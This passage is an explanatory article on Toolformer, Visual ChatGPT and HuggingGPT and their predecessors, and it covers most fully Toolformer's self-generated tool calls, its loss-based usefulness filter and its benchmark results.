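# Toolformer, Visual ChatGPT and HuggingGPT: three early ways for language models to use external tools

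## Language models and tools before 2023

Tool use means that a language model hands part of a task to an outside program, or tool, and continues from the result. The tool can be a calculator, a search engine or another AI model, such as one that captions images. Three research teams published designs of this kind within two months of each other in early 2023. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model on tool calls that the model itself had written. *Visual ChatGPT* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) used written instructions to let ChatGPT, then a text-only chatbot, direct a set of image models. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) had ChatGPT plan a whole task and pass the parts to models from a public library.

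### Next-token prediction and its gaps

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, software picks one of the likely tokens, appends it and runs the model again. Training applies the same operation to text that already exists. The prediction loss, also called cross entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, added up over the text:

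L = −Σ log p(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

The right token adds about 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss.

This procedure produces fluent text, but the models of 2022 had surprising gaps in their abilities. The best documented is arithmetic. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, on additions of two to five digits, with 2,000 problems for each length. GPT-3 solved all the two-digit problems, 80.2% of the three-digit ones, about a quarter of the four-digit ones and only about 9% of the five-digit ones. Memorization explains little of this pattern, since only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions appeared in the training data, and many wrong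 answers contained errors such as a forgotten carry. Tokenization is part of the problem. According to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a fixed vocabulary splits large numbers in unpredictable ways, and accuracy closely follows how often the numbers in a problem occur in ordinary text.

Language models also lack recent facts, because their weights stop changing when training ends. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) gives as examples the current date, the exchange rate between the dollar and the Moroccan dirham, and the client list in a company's database. A larger model does not help with any of these. Schick and colleagues add that models tend to make up facts they lack.

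A model trained only on text cannot take in or produce images. Models that handled both text and images already existed, and Shen and colleagues cite Flamingo, BLIP-2 and Kosmos-1. Wu and colleagues objected that training such a model takes a great deal of data and computing power, and that adding sound or video later might require training another.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

Developers can get a trained model to do a new task mainly by fine-tuning or prompting. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by continuing its training on examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, and the user instead puts an instruction, often with a few worked examples, into the text that the model continues. Brown and colleagues usually gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, as many as its input limit of 2,048 tokens allowed. Such examples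 can greatly improve accuracy. On four-digit addition, GPT-3 scored 4% with an instruction alone, 14% with one example and 25.5% with a full set.

Fine-tuning needs a new dataset for every task, and Brown and colleagues warned that the resulting model may do poorly on anything outside that dataset. Prompting takes less computation, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, because it doesn't require calculating how each weight should change. But whatever the model needs to know about the task must fit into the prompt every time, and in 2020 prompted models often scored well below fine-tuned ones. Designers face the same choice with tools, since they can either train calculator calls into the weights or describe the calculator in the prompt and rely on the model to follow the description.

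### One tool call, step by step

Schick and colleagues illustrate a tool call with a sentence about a test that 400 out of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed. When a model reaches the point where the percentage belongs, it can either write a number directly or open a tool call. To make the call, it must name a tool, and here a calculator fits better than a search engine or a calendar. It must also write the input, 400 / 1400. The model does all of this by producing text. Separate software then recognises the agreed marker for a call, pauses the model, performs the division and inserts the result, 0.29, into the text. The model resumes with that result in its input and writes 29%.

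The model does everything except the division by ordinary next-token prediction, which is why tools fit so easily into language models. *Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) makes the more general point that a model can call outside modules while keeping the standard objective of predicting missing tokens. Because the model predicts each step, each can also go wrong separately. The model may call the calculator when it has no need to, pick the search engine instead, or write the wrong division, 1400 / 400, which the calculator then solves correctly.

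The tool's reply can also be wrong, and it matters whether the error is visible. If the model writes "400 out of 1400" as its input, a simple calculator cannot parse it and returns an error message. This is a loud failure, because the reply shows that something went wrong and often what to fix. If the input is right but the calculator is broken and returns 0.59, the failure is silent. The result is well-formed, so nothing in the text marks it as an error, and the model will write 59% unless its own computation registers that 400 is less than half of 1,400.

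Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) drew this distinction in *Tools Fail* with similar cases. Their loud example is a calculator that rejects 15 x 58 because it requires an asterisk for multiplication, and their silent one is a calculator that returns 21 for (2 + 3) * 5. They list three conditions for a correct result: the input is accurate, the tool has enough context, and the tool itself works. *RITE* (2026), a study of shopping agents, uses their criterion for silent errors and excludes mistakes that arise only in the model's own reasoning. By that definition, the reversed division, 1400 / 400, is not a silent tool failure, although its result looks just as plausible. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) and several earlier experiments found that silent failures are the hardest kind for models to handle.

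### Four earlier systems

Researchers had wanted AI systems to use tools long before 2023. *Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (Qin, Hu and colleagues, 2023) attributes the slow early progress to weak models, because supervised learning did not capture the complex operations that tools require and trial and error could not handle so many possible actions. Large language models changed that, since they already had some understanding of instructions and the world. Four systems from 2021 and 2022 show what researchers tried next.

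In December 2021, OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser and a short list of commands for using it, such as sending a query to Bing, following a link, scrolling and quoting a passage. GPT-3 had not learned the format of these commands, so the team recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the browser and fine-tuned the model to imitate them. The team also trained a second model on people's judgments of which answer was better in about 21,500 pairs. When this second model picked the best of 64 answers from the largest version of WebGPT, human raters preferred the chosen answer to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time.

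That is a strong result, but it took a lot of human labour, and a tool with different commands would presumably have needed new demonstrations. WebGPT also sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages, in one case to support the view that the power of thought can make a wish come true. It struggled with questions unlike those in its training.

In May 2022, Karpas and colleagues at the AI company AI21 Labs described a more modular design called MRKL (pronounced "miracle"). A neural network called a router sends each request to an expert module, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database. If no module fits, the request goes to a general language model. The researchers focused on the difficulty of extracting the right numbers and operation from a sentence and passing them to the calculator. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on only one-digit additions. With the calculator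 doing the sums, the system then added numbers of up to nine digits without error.

Changes in phrasing caused more difficulty than larger numbers. After training on numbers written as digits, accuracy fell to 15.6% when the test spelled the numbers out in words, though training on words carried over to digits almost perfectly. The calculator handled the arithmetic, so the remaining difficulty was interpreting the language. Each new module also requires retraining the router, and the paper leaves how to choose well among modules for a separate discussion.

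Three weeks later, Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel (2022) at Google published *TALM*, which described a method that needed fewer demonstrations. The model calls a tool by writing plain text. One marker names the tool and opens its input, and a second triggers the tool. The software then appends the result. For question answering, the team first fine-tuned the model on 150 demonstrations. The model then tried up to 600 tool-use sequences for each training question. The team added the sequences that ended in the known correct answer to the training set and repeated the process.

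On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, a model with 220 million weights and a search tool beat one with 3 billion weights and no tool. The comparison slightly favored the tool, because its index contained only the Wikipedia passages that answered the dataset's questions. A test with a public search engine was more persuasive. When asked about Wordle, the model with search produced a correct description of the five-letter guessing game, while the model without it produced "a word generator". The method needs a dataset with known answers for each task, and the paper tested only single-step tasks.

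*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, October 2022), from Princeton and Google, used prompting without further training in its main experiments. It prompted PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, with a handful of examples written by people. Each example repeats a sequence of a thought in plain language, an action such as a Wikipedia search, and the observation that the search returns, until it reaches an answer. The model continues this pattern on a new question. Because each thought can draw on the previous observation, the model can follow a poor search with a better one.

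ReAct's results with Wikipedia were mixed. On FEVER, a fact-checking test, it scored 60.9%, against 56.3% for the same model reasoning step by step without a tool. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on two or more articles, it scored slightly lower, 27.4% against 29.4%. In a hand-checked sample, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without a tool and none of ReAct's. Searches that returned nothing useful accounted for 23% of ReAct's failures, and the model sometimes repeated the same thoughts and actions in a loop.

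ReAct's clearest gain came in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, where its best run completed 71% of the tasks, compared with 45% for the best run without written thoughts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) casts doubt on whether the written thoughts explain this gain. It attributes performance in such tasks to the close resemblance between the prompt's examples and the problem at hand, and finds that small changes to the examples, such as synonyms, can reduce performance. If that is right, the prompt conveys less of a general method than it seems to. Yao and colleagues also noted that complex tasks need more demonstrations than a prompt can hold.

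### Three new systems and two questions

Toolformer, which appeared in February 2023, identified two problems with this earlier work. Some of it needed large amounts of human annotation, and the rest worked only where someone had decided in advance which tool a task required. Toolformer instead has the model generate its own tool calls and keeps only those whose results make the following text easier to predict. Visual ChatGPT and HuggingGPT followed in March, and both rely on prompting, as ReAct does. HuggingGPT calls Toolformer the pioneering work in placing tool calls inside text, though TALM had done so about nine months before Toolformer.

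These designs and their successors can be compared by what the training or the prompt teaches the model. WebGPT learned to imitate people using a browser, TALM learned which tool calls lead to a correct answer, and the MRKL router learned to extract inputs for tools. ReAct relied on the prompt, which has no lasting effect on the model.

The design also makes assumptions about its tools. Sun and colleagues found that most methods for recovering from errors assume that a good input guarantees a good output and that the tool will signal any error. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) identifies two other common assumptions, that the user's request contains enough detail and that the necessary tool is available. Trusting a working calculator is reasonable, and Karpas and colleagues could attribute every wrong answer in their arithmetic tests to the calculator's input.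 That trust is a much bigger assumption when the tool is a search engine, or another neural network that can misidentify what is in a picture.

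## How Toolformer learns to call tools from its own predictions

Toolformer began as GPT-J, an openly available language model with 6.7 billion weights that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. Schick and colleagues, working mainly at Meta AI, wanted this model to learn tool use without thousands of human demonstrations. Demonstrations are costly, and they may mark the wrong places to use a tool, because people and models do not need help with the same things. In a podcast interview, Schick and colleagues gave the example of Joe Biden's birthplace, which a large model such as GPT-3 may already know but the much smaller GPT-J may have to look up.

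Toolformer has GPT-J add tool calls to ordinary web text, then fine-tunes the model on that text with only the helpful calls kept. The method needs no dataset of questions with known answers, because a useful result should help the model predict words already in the web text.

### The five tools

A tool has to meet two conditions. Its input and output must be text, and someone must be able to write a few examples of its use. Schick and colleagues picked five tools that work in quite different ways:

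- The question answering system is Atlas, a separate language model that retrieves documents and gives short factual answers, for instance that the Knights of Columbus began in New Haven, Connecticut.
- The Wikipedia search engine matches the words of a query and returns short passages, from which the model must extract what it needs.
- The calculator is a simple Python script that adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides, and rounds to two decimal places.
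- The translation system, a neural network with 600 million weights, translates a phrase from any of 200 languages into English.
- The calendar takes no input and returns the current date.

Atlas, the search engine and the translation system can all return a fluent result that is wrong or irrelevant.

### Proposing the calls

The team wrote one prompt for each tool. The prompt for Atlas tells the model to add questions that would help complete a text, and then gives worked examples. One example takes the text "Joe Biden was born in Scranton, Pennsylvania" and puts the call "Where was Joe Biden born?" just before "Scranton" and "In which state is Scranton?" just before "Pennsylvania". Each prompt contains two to five such examples, and the five prompts contain 18 in total, far fewer than the roughly 6,000 demonstrations used for WebGPT or the 150 from which TALM started on question answering.

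A call consists of the tool's name followed by its input in parentheses, all inside square brackets. After the software runs the call, it adds an arrow and the result before the closing bracket. The team used ordinary characters for these markers to avoid changing GPT-J's vocabulary.

After the examples, the prompt presents a new passage from CCNet, a collection of cleaned web pages. The software then goes through the passage and calculates, for every position i, how probable GPT-J finds an opening bracket at that point:

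pᵢ = p(opening bracket | prompt, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xᵢ₋₁ are the tokens of the passage before position i. The software keeps up to five positions where pᵢ exceeds 0.05. At each one, GPT-J writes up to five different calls, so one passage can produce up to 25 candidates for a single tool. If GPT-J doesn't close the bracket, the software discards the candidate.

These settings produced too few calls for the calculator and the translation system. For both tools, the team removed the minimum probability and allowed ten calls at each of 20 positions, or up to 200 candidates per passage. To save computation, they preselected passages where the tool was likely to help. For the calculator, they looked for three numbers close together, one of them the result of an operation on the other two, or for phrases such as "total of" and "average of" before a number. They also kept a random 1% of the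 other documents that contained three or more numbers. For translation, they chose paragraphs in which foreign text appeared between stretches of English.

Today's date doesn't help a model predict the text of an old web page, so for the training data, Toolformer had the calendar return the date the page appeared, estimated from its URL. Only about 18% of the documents had a date in their URL.

According to Schick and colleagues, between 90% and 99% of the sampled calls were useless, depending on the tool. Their conference slides give three questions that the model might place before "the Steel City" in the sentence "Pittsburgh is known as the Steel City". One asks for the city's other name, one for its state, and one for the second city in Pennsylvania. Atlas can answer all three correctly, but only the first answer helps the model predict the words that follow. The team sampled far more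 calls than it needed and relied on the next step to remove the bad ones.

When GPT-J inserts calls into a passage, its prompt contains the whole passage, so it can draw on text that comes after the call. That later text doesn't exist yet when the model generates new text. Schick and colleagues therefore removed translation calls whose foreign phrase appeared only after the call. They describe no similar check for the other tools, so some of the surviving questions and search terms probably depend on information the model would not yet have when generating new text.

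### The usefulness filter

The software runs every candidate call and receives a piece of text as the result. It then measures how well GPT-J predicts the original passage from position i onward, using a weighted form of the prediction loss:

Lᵢ(z) = −Σ wⱼ₋ᵢ · log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), summed over j = i, i + 1, …, n

In this formula n is the length of the passage, and z is a piece of extra text that the software places in front of it. The filter compares three choices of z: nothing at all, the call without its result, and the call with its result. They give two quantities:

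L⁺ = Lᵢ(call with result)

L⁻ = min( Lᵢ(nothing), Lᵢ(call without result) )

The filter keeps the call if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the team sets for each tool. The difference on the left is the call's gain, which the team's slides call its usefulness.

The weights restrict the comparison to the five tokens right after the call. Their raw weights are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and all later tokens have a weight of 0. Dividing by the sum, 3, makes the weights add up to 1. A result that only becomes relevant a paragraph later therefore does not affect the comparison, which encourages calls close to where the model needs the information.

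The extra text goes at the front of the passage, although the call will end up in the middle. GPT-J has not yet been trained on text containing tool calls and has only the examples in the prompt, so a bracketed call halfway through a sentence would make the following words harder to predict, whatever result the tool returned.

L⁻ is the smaller of two losses because a question can reveal part of its answer. In the Pittsburgh example on the slides, the loss on "the Steel City" is 2.5 with no call, 2.1 when the model sees the question about another name for Pittsburgh, and 0.8 when it also sees the answer. The filter subtracts 0.8 from 2.1 rather than from 2.5, so the gain is 1.3 instead of 1.7 and includes only what the tool contributed.

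A call with an empty result cannot pass the filter, because L⁺ then equals the loss for the call without a result and the gain is at most zero. Toolformer's calculator returns nothing for an invalid expression, so the filter removes all such calls without a special rule.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, but the calculation is Toolformer's. In the sentence about the 1,400 people who took a test, the candidate call comes just before "29" in "400 (or 29%) passed the". The call is Calculator(400 / 1400), which returns 0.29. The table gives the probability of each of the next five tokens under the three conditions.

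| Token | Weight | No call | Call without result | Call with result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.333 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| % | 0.267 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| ) | 0.200 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| passed | 0.133 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| the | 0.067 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weighted loss | | 1.56 | 1.42 | 0.41 |

With no call, "29" contributes 0.333 × 3.91, or 1.30, to the loss of 1.56, because the model gave it a probability of only 0.02. Including the division without its result lowers the loss slightly, to 1.42, perhaps because it suggests that a calculated number will follow. L⁻ is the smaller of these two losses, 1.42. L⁺, the loss with both the call and its result, is 0.41, so the gain is 1.01. The filter keeps this call at a threshold of 0.5 or 1.0 and drops it at 2.0.

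A gain of 1.0 is quite a demanding threshold. The first token has a weight of one third, so if a result helps with that token only, the token's probability must rise by a factor of e³, or roughly 20. In the example it rises exactly twentyfold, from 0.03 to 0.60, which yields a gain of 0.999, and the small improvement in the percent sign brings the total above 1.0. A threshold of 0.5 would require a rise of about 4.5 times, and a threshold of 2.0 about 400 times.

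This also means that the filter mostly rejects calls whose results the model can already predict. A token that starts with a probability above 5% cannot become twenty times as likely, so it cannot produce a gain of 1.0 by itself. If GPT-J had already predicted with high probability that 400 out of 1,400 is 29%, the filter would have dropped the division even though its result was correct. What a model can learn from the surviving calls therefore depends on which model scored them.

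### The filter on real web pages

Schick and colleagues published ten calls from CCNet, with each call's gain and their own judgment of whether it was useful. The highest gain, 5.49, came from a search in a passage about the Flodden Window, a war memorial in an English church. The query "War memorial Flodden" returned a passage naming Sir Richard Assheton as the man who had the window made. The next words on the web page are "Sir Richard Assheton of Middleton", a name GPT-J could hardly have guessed without the search result.

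Other useful calls score lower. A question about the length of the Nile has a gain of 2.08, and dividing 735 by 499 in a passage about temperatures on Venus has a gain of 1.59. In both cases the result matches the next figure in the text. A calendar call scores 2.11 because it returns "Thursday, March 9, 2017" in a notice about Friday's opening hours, where the next words are "March 10".

The filter can also give a positive score to a result that has nothing to do with the text. One web page contains the line "Catch this fast train to success!" GPT-J inserted the search "Fast train success", which returned a passage about a 1971 hit single. The song is irrelevant to the page's next words, "Don't wait weeks and", yet the gain is 0.92. Lower loss is an imperfect measure of usefulness because text can become easier to predict for reasons unrelated to the information in the result.

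One mistaken division shows the filter working as intended. A medical text reports that "85 patients (23%)" reached a hospital ward alive and that 65% of them had a heart condition. Just before the 65%, GPT-J inserted 85 / 23, treating the percentage as a number of patients. The calculator correctly returned 3.70, but that doesn't help predict 65, and the gain is −0.02. The filter rejects the call because the result doesn't fit the text, and it doesn't need to identify whether the tool or the input was wrong.

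The threshold determines which of these calls reach the training data. The team set it at 1.0 for question answering, search and the calendar, and at 0.5 for the calculator and translation. The filter rejects the search for "Fast train success" because its gain is just under 1.0. It keeps a translation of a Portuguese heading about schools in Jersey, with a gain of 0.70. A calendar call before the words "Easter Egg Hunt" has a gain of only 0.33, so the filter rejects it, although the team considered it useful.

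With these thresholds, the filter's decisions match the team's judgment on all but one of the ten calls, the Easter egg hunt. This is encouraging, but the team chose the ten calls as illustrations, so the result doesn't show how often the filter is right across the tens of thousands of calls it accepted.

### The surviving examples and the fine-tuning

The number of texts with at least one surviving call varies enormously between tools:

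| Tool | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1.0 | τ = 2.0 | Threshold used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 51,987 | 18,526 | 5,135 | 1.0 |
| Wikipedia search | 207,241 | 60,974 | 13,944 | 1.0 |
| Calculator | 3,680 | 994 | 138 | 0.5 |
| Calendar | 61,811 | 20,587 | 3,007 | 1.0 |
| Translation | 3,156 | 1,034 | 229 | 0.5 |

The team set a lower threshold for the calculator and translation, accepting weaker evidence that a call was useful, because these tools had the fewest examples. At a threshold of 1.0, each would have had only about a thousand examples, and at 2.0 the calculator would have had 138. Web pages seldom contain a calculation whose result GPT-J cannot predict, so the team processed more than a million documents to find a few thousand useful calculator calls.

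Toolformer also used no more than 25,000 examples per tool, a limit that affected only Wikipedia search. With this limit, the figures in the table add up to at most about 71,000 texts, with nearly seven times as many for search as for the calculator. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes how later collections of tool-use data moved from this kind of self-annotation to synthetic examples.

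After handling each tool separately, the software merges the surviving calls and inserts each one, with its result, at its position in the original passage. The end of the example now reads "400 (or [Calculator(400 / 1400) → 0.29] 29%) passed the test". Some passages contain calls to more than one tool, but none of these calls uses the result of another, because GPT-J wrote them all independently.

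The team then fine-tuned GPT-J on these passages by ordinary next-token prediction, in up to 2,000 steps of 128 passages each. Every 500 steps they measured how well the model predicted 1,000 other CCNet texts, and they kept the version that did best. Apart from the inserted calls, the passages are unchanged web text of a kind GPT-J could have seen in its original training, so the team hoped it would keep its general abilities. They tested this separately.

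Fine-tuning teaches the model several skills through one objective, predicting the next token. To predict an opening bracket, the model must learn when a call is likely to help. To predict the text inside the brackets, it must choose a tool and write the input, and to predict the words after the closing bracket, it must use the result. Nobody labels these skills separately or tells the model which tool suits which task.

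In the interview, Schick and colleagues gave another argument for inserting calls into training text. Web pages usually state a number or a fact without the calculation or lookup behind it. A model trained on such a page has to predict the answer anyway, which may strengthen its tendency to make things up. A tool call restores some of the missing context. The argument is plausible, but it is about how models in general come to invent facts. Supporting it would require testing whether Toolformer invents fewer facts when its tools are off.

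TALM, by contrast, had kept tool calls that led to a known correct answer. *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* (Luo, Gema and colleagues, 2025) later returned to this criterion. Checking the answer is a more direct test of whether the tool helped with a task than Toolformer's filter, but the filter works on almost any text.

### Calling a tool while writing

After fine-tuning, Toolformer writes its calls without the prompts that contained worked examples. When it writes the arrow, the software pauses it and inserts the result and the closing bracket.

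In most of its experiments, Toolformer starts a tool call whenever the opening bracket is among the ten most likely next tokens. The usual method, which picks the most likely token at every step, would start a call only when the bracket ranked first. The change makes the model use tools much more often. Toolformer also allows only one call per input, so that the model cannot get stuck making calls without ever producing an answer.

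Atlas also changes between training and use. The team annotated the web text with a smaller version of Atlas because they had millions of calls to run, then gave the finished Toolformer a larger one. The method does not require the two to match. The model learned how much Atlas's answers help from the smaller version, and the larger one is presumably right more often. A developer could also substitute a worse tool, and the model would still call it as it had learned to in training.

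### What training assumes about the tools

Toolformer's training includes a check on its tools that is absent when the model is in use. This is an inference from the method, since the paper does not discuss it in these terms. The filter can test each result against the words that came next in the text, the tokens "that we know to be correct", as Schick and colleagues described them in the interview. Suppose that the calculator in the worked example is broken and returns 0.59. In invented numbers, the wrong result might lower the probability of "29" from 0.03 to 0.01. The loss would then rise to 1.79, the gain would be −0.37, and the filter would discard the call. The filter can thus catch a wrong result that produces no error message, without checking the arithmetic.

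When Toolformer writes something new, no such continuation exists, and the procedure has no other step that would check the result.

The filter may even make this problem worse. It removes most of the cases in which a tool's result and the following text disagree, which could teach a model that tools are sometimes wrong. Training on the remaining passages, where the two nearly always agree, encourages the model to rely on whatever appears after the arrow, regardless of how reliable the tool is. Other systems do over-rely on tools in this way. In a test of image-reading agents with roughly labeled data, *ToolGate* (2026) found that a wrong tool result overturned a correct answer in 13.9% of cases.

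The training filter treats the web page as correct, so if the page contains an error, the filter may reject a correct result and keep one that repeats the error. An irrelevant result can also have a positive gain, as the search about the fast train shows. The known continuation therefore screens out many bad results, but not all of them.

Schick and colleagues remarked that some noise among the surviving calls can be useful, because it forces the model not to follow every result blindly. If a passage contains a search result about a pop song and then continues on another subject, the model can predict the rest well only by ignoring that result. The paper does not test this idea, for example by comparing a model trained on cleaner calls with one trained on noisier calls.

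A later experiment on retrieval makes the idea more credible. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 to answer questions using retrieved passages. At each step they gave the model the top search result, a low-ranked result or a passage retrieved for a different question, with equal probability. About 1,000 training questions were enough to teach the model to ignore irrelevant passages. Given only random passages, it did about as well as a model trained without retrieval, and it still benefited from good passages.

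However, Yoran and colleagues deliberately added large amounts of noise. The noise in Toolformer's data is whatever got past the filter, and nobody measured how much there was, though a higher threshold would presumably leave less. The noise Yoran and colleagues added was also fairly easy to recognize, since the wording of a passage often shows that it is about the wrong subject. A calculator result of 0.59 instead of 0.29 doesn't look wrong in this way, so practice in ignoring irrelevant passages may do little to prepare a model for it.

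## What Toolformer's experiments showed, and later tests of the idea

Schick and colleagues tested the finished Toolformer on tasks where at least one of its five tools should help. Each prompt gave an instruction in plain language, with no worked examples and no mention of a tool. This was a harder test than earlier systems such as TALM faced, because those systems had been given examples from the same dataset.

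### The models in the comparison

Four of the six models in the comparison start from the same 6.7 billion weights. The first is GPT-J as EleutherAI released it. The second is GPT-J fine-tuned on the same web pages as Toolformer, but without the tool calls. The third is Toolformer, and the fourth is Toolformer with its calls disabled. The fourth has the same trained weights as the third, but the probability of the opening bracket is set to zero so that the model can never start a call.

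Fine-tuning taught the model to call tools, but it also exposed the model to thousands of correct calculations and looked-up facts, some of which it may have absorbed. The disabled version helps separate these two effects. Comparing it with Toolformer shows how much the calls contribute while the model is answering, and comparing it with the GPT-J trained on plain pages shows what the model learned from the annotated text.

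The other two models are OPT, with 66 billion weights, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, about 10 and 25 times as many as GPT-J. The team used the original GPT-3, which OpenAI had not fine-tuned to follow instructions. That probably lowered its scores, since the prompts contained only instructions.

### The scores

These are results from 2023, in percent correct:

| Test | GPT-J | GPT-J, plain pages | Toolformer, disabled | Toolformer | OPT | GPT-3 |
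|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (facts) | 17.8 | 19.2 | 22.1 | 33.8 | 21.6 | 26.8 |
| Google-RE (facts) | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 11.5 | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| T-REx (facts) | 31.9 | 33.2 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 30.1 | 39.8 |
| ASDiv (arithmetic) | 7.5 | 9.6 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 5.2 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 29.4 | 4.9 | 10.0 |
| MAWPS (arithmetic) | 9.9 | 9.3 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 7.9 | 19.8 |
| WebQS (questions) | 18.5 | 18.4 | 18.9 | 26.3 | 18.6 | 29.0 |
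| Natural Questions | 12.8 | 12.2 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 11.4 | 22.6 |
| TriviaQA (questions) | 43.9 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 45.7 | 65.9 |
| TEMPLAMA (changing facts) | 13.7 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 16.3 | 14.5 | 15.5 |
| DATESET (dates) | 3.9 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The scoring was lenient. For facts and dates, an answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first five words the model wrote. For question answering, the limit was 20 words. For arithmetic, the number checked was the first one after an equals sign if the model wrote one, and otherwise the first number in the answer.

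Toolformer gained most on arithmetic. It used the calculator on 97.9% of the problems, and on ASDiv, a set of short word problems, it scored 40.4, nearly three times GPT-3's score. With tool calls disabled, it scored 14.8, while GPT-J trained on the pages without annotations scored 9.6. About 5 points of the gain came from training on annotated text and about 26 from live calls. Toolformer still got most of the ASDiv problems wrong. A calculator does not make arithmetic mistakes, so the remaining errors probably came mainly from working out what to calculate.

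In the tests of facts, the model supplies the missing last word of a statement. The team disabled Wikipedia search because the statements come from Wikipedia, which would have given the tool an unfair advantage. Toolformer called Atlas, the question answering system, in 98.1% of cases, and on T-REx it beat GPT-3 by almost 14 points. But Atlas is itself a language model built for this kind of question. The result therefore shows that a small model can learn when and how to call a specialized system, but not that the small model contains more factual knowledge than GPT-3.

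For the three sets of questions, the team instead switched off Atlas, whose training had included Natural Questions. Toolformer then used Wikipedia search for 99.3% of the questions and scored lower than GPT-3 on all three sets. Search added 5 points to the disabled version's score on Natural Questions and only 2 on TriviaQA, whereas Atlas had added almost 19 on T-REx. Schick and colleagues blame the simple search engine, which often returned pages that clearly didn't match the query, and the model's inability to try again.

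Counting calls as well as correct answers helps explain Toolformer's results on the two date tests. One of them, DATESET, asks questions such as what day of the week it was 30 days ago. Toolformer scored 27.3, compared with 5.9 with calls disabled. It called the calendar for 54.8% of the questions, and the paper credits the calendar with the whole improvement. But the calendar supplies only today's date, so the model has to count the days itself. Even if every correct answer followed a calendar call, half of those calls were followed by a wrong answer.

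TEMPLAMA tests facts that change over the years, such as which club Cristiano Ronaldo plays for. Toolformer did best here too, but the small gain came from Atlas and the search engine. The model used the calendar in only 0.2% of cases.

### Questions in other languages

The multilingual results were mixed. In MLQA, the model receives an English paragraph and a question about it in another language, so translating the question into English should help.

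| Language | GPT-J | GPT-J, plain pages | Toolformer, disabled | Toolformer | GPT-J, question in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 15.2 | 15.7 | 19.8 | 20.6 | 24.3 |
| German | 16.5 | 14.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 27.0 |
| Hindi | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 23.9 |
| Vietnamese | 8.2 | 8.3 | 10.1 | 10.6 | 23.3 |
| Chinese | 18.2 | 13.7 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 23.1 |
| Arabic | 8.2 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 23.6 |

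Toolformer scored higher with tool calls enabled than with them disabled in all six languages, but never by more than 2 points. In German, Chinese and Arabic, it did worse than GPT-J, the model it was built from. The fine-tuning data is probably the cause, because fine-tuning GPT-J on the web pages without tool calls also lowered its scores in these three languages. Schick and colleagues suspect that the pages differ too much from GPT-J's original training data.

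The last column roughly estimates the scores possible with perfect translation, and Toolformer is far below it in most languages. For Hindi, this is because the model translated only 7.3% of the questions. For the other languages, it called the translation system in 63.8% to 94.9% of cases but still gained little. Either the translations were poor or the model used them poorly, and the scores don't show which. The larger models did even worse in most languages, mainly because they did not answer in English as instructed.

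### General ability and model size

To check whether fine-tuning had harmed GPT-J's general abilities, the team measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss per token (lower is better). On new pages from CCNet, GPT-J scored 10.6, while the model fine-tuned on plain pages and Toolformer with calls disabled both scored 10.5. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, GPT-J scored 9.9 and the other two 10.3. Fine-tuning on these pages therefore slightly raised perplexity on WikiText, and including calls in the pages did not raise it further. The team could not measure perplexity with calls enabled, because that would require summing the probabilities of every call the model might make at every position.

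The researchers also repeated the training, with three of the tools, on four smaller models from OpenAI's GPT-2 family. The models with 124 million and 355 million weights did about equally well with and without tools. Tools clearly helped only at about 775 million weights, except for Wikipedia search, which also helped the smaller models, perhaps because it is easy to use. Larger models answered more questions without tools, but they also used tools better, so the gap between their scores with and without tools did not close even for GPT-J. The results from these five models don't show whether it would close for a model many times larger.

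### When the model starts a call

The scores above depend on Toolformer's rule of starting a call whenever the opening bracket is among the ten most likely next tokens. The team compared this rule with stricter ones on T-REx and WebQS, including greedy decoding, where the bracket must rank first:

| Bracket must rank in the top | T-REx: calls | T-REx: score | T-REx: score without a call | WebQS: calls | WebQS: score |
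|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (calls disabled) | 0% | 34.9 | 34.9 | 0% | 18.9 |
| 1 | 40.3% | 47.8 | 44.3 | 8.5% | 19.3 |
| 3 | 82.8% | 52.9 | 29.0 | 99.3% | 26.3 |
| 10 | 98.1% | 53.5 | 22.5 | 100% | 26.3 |

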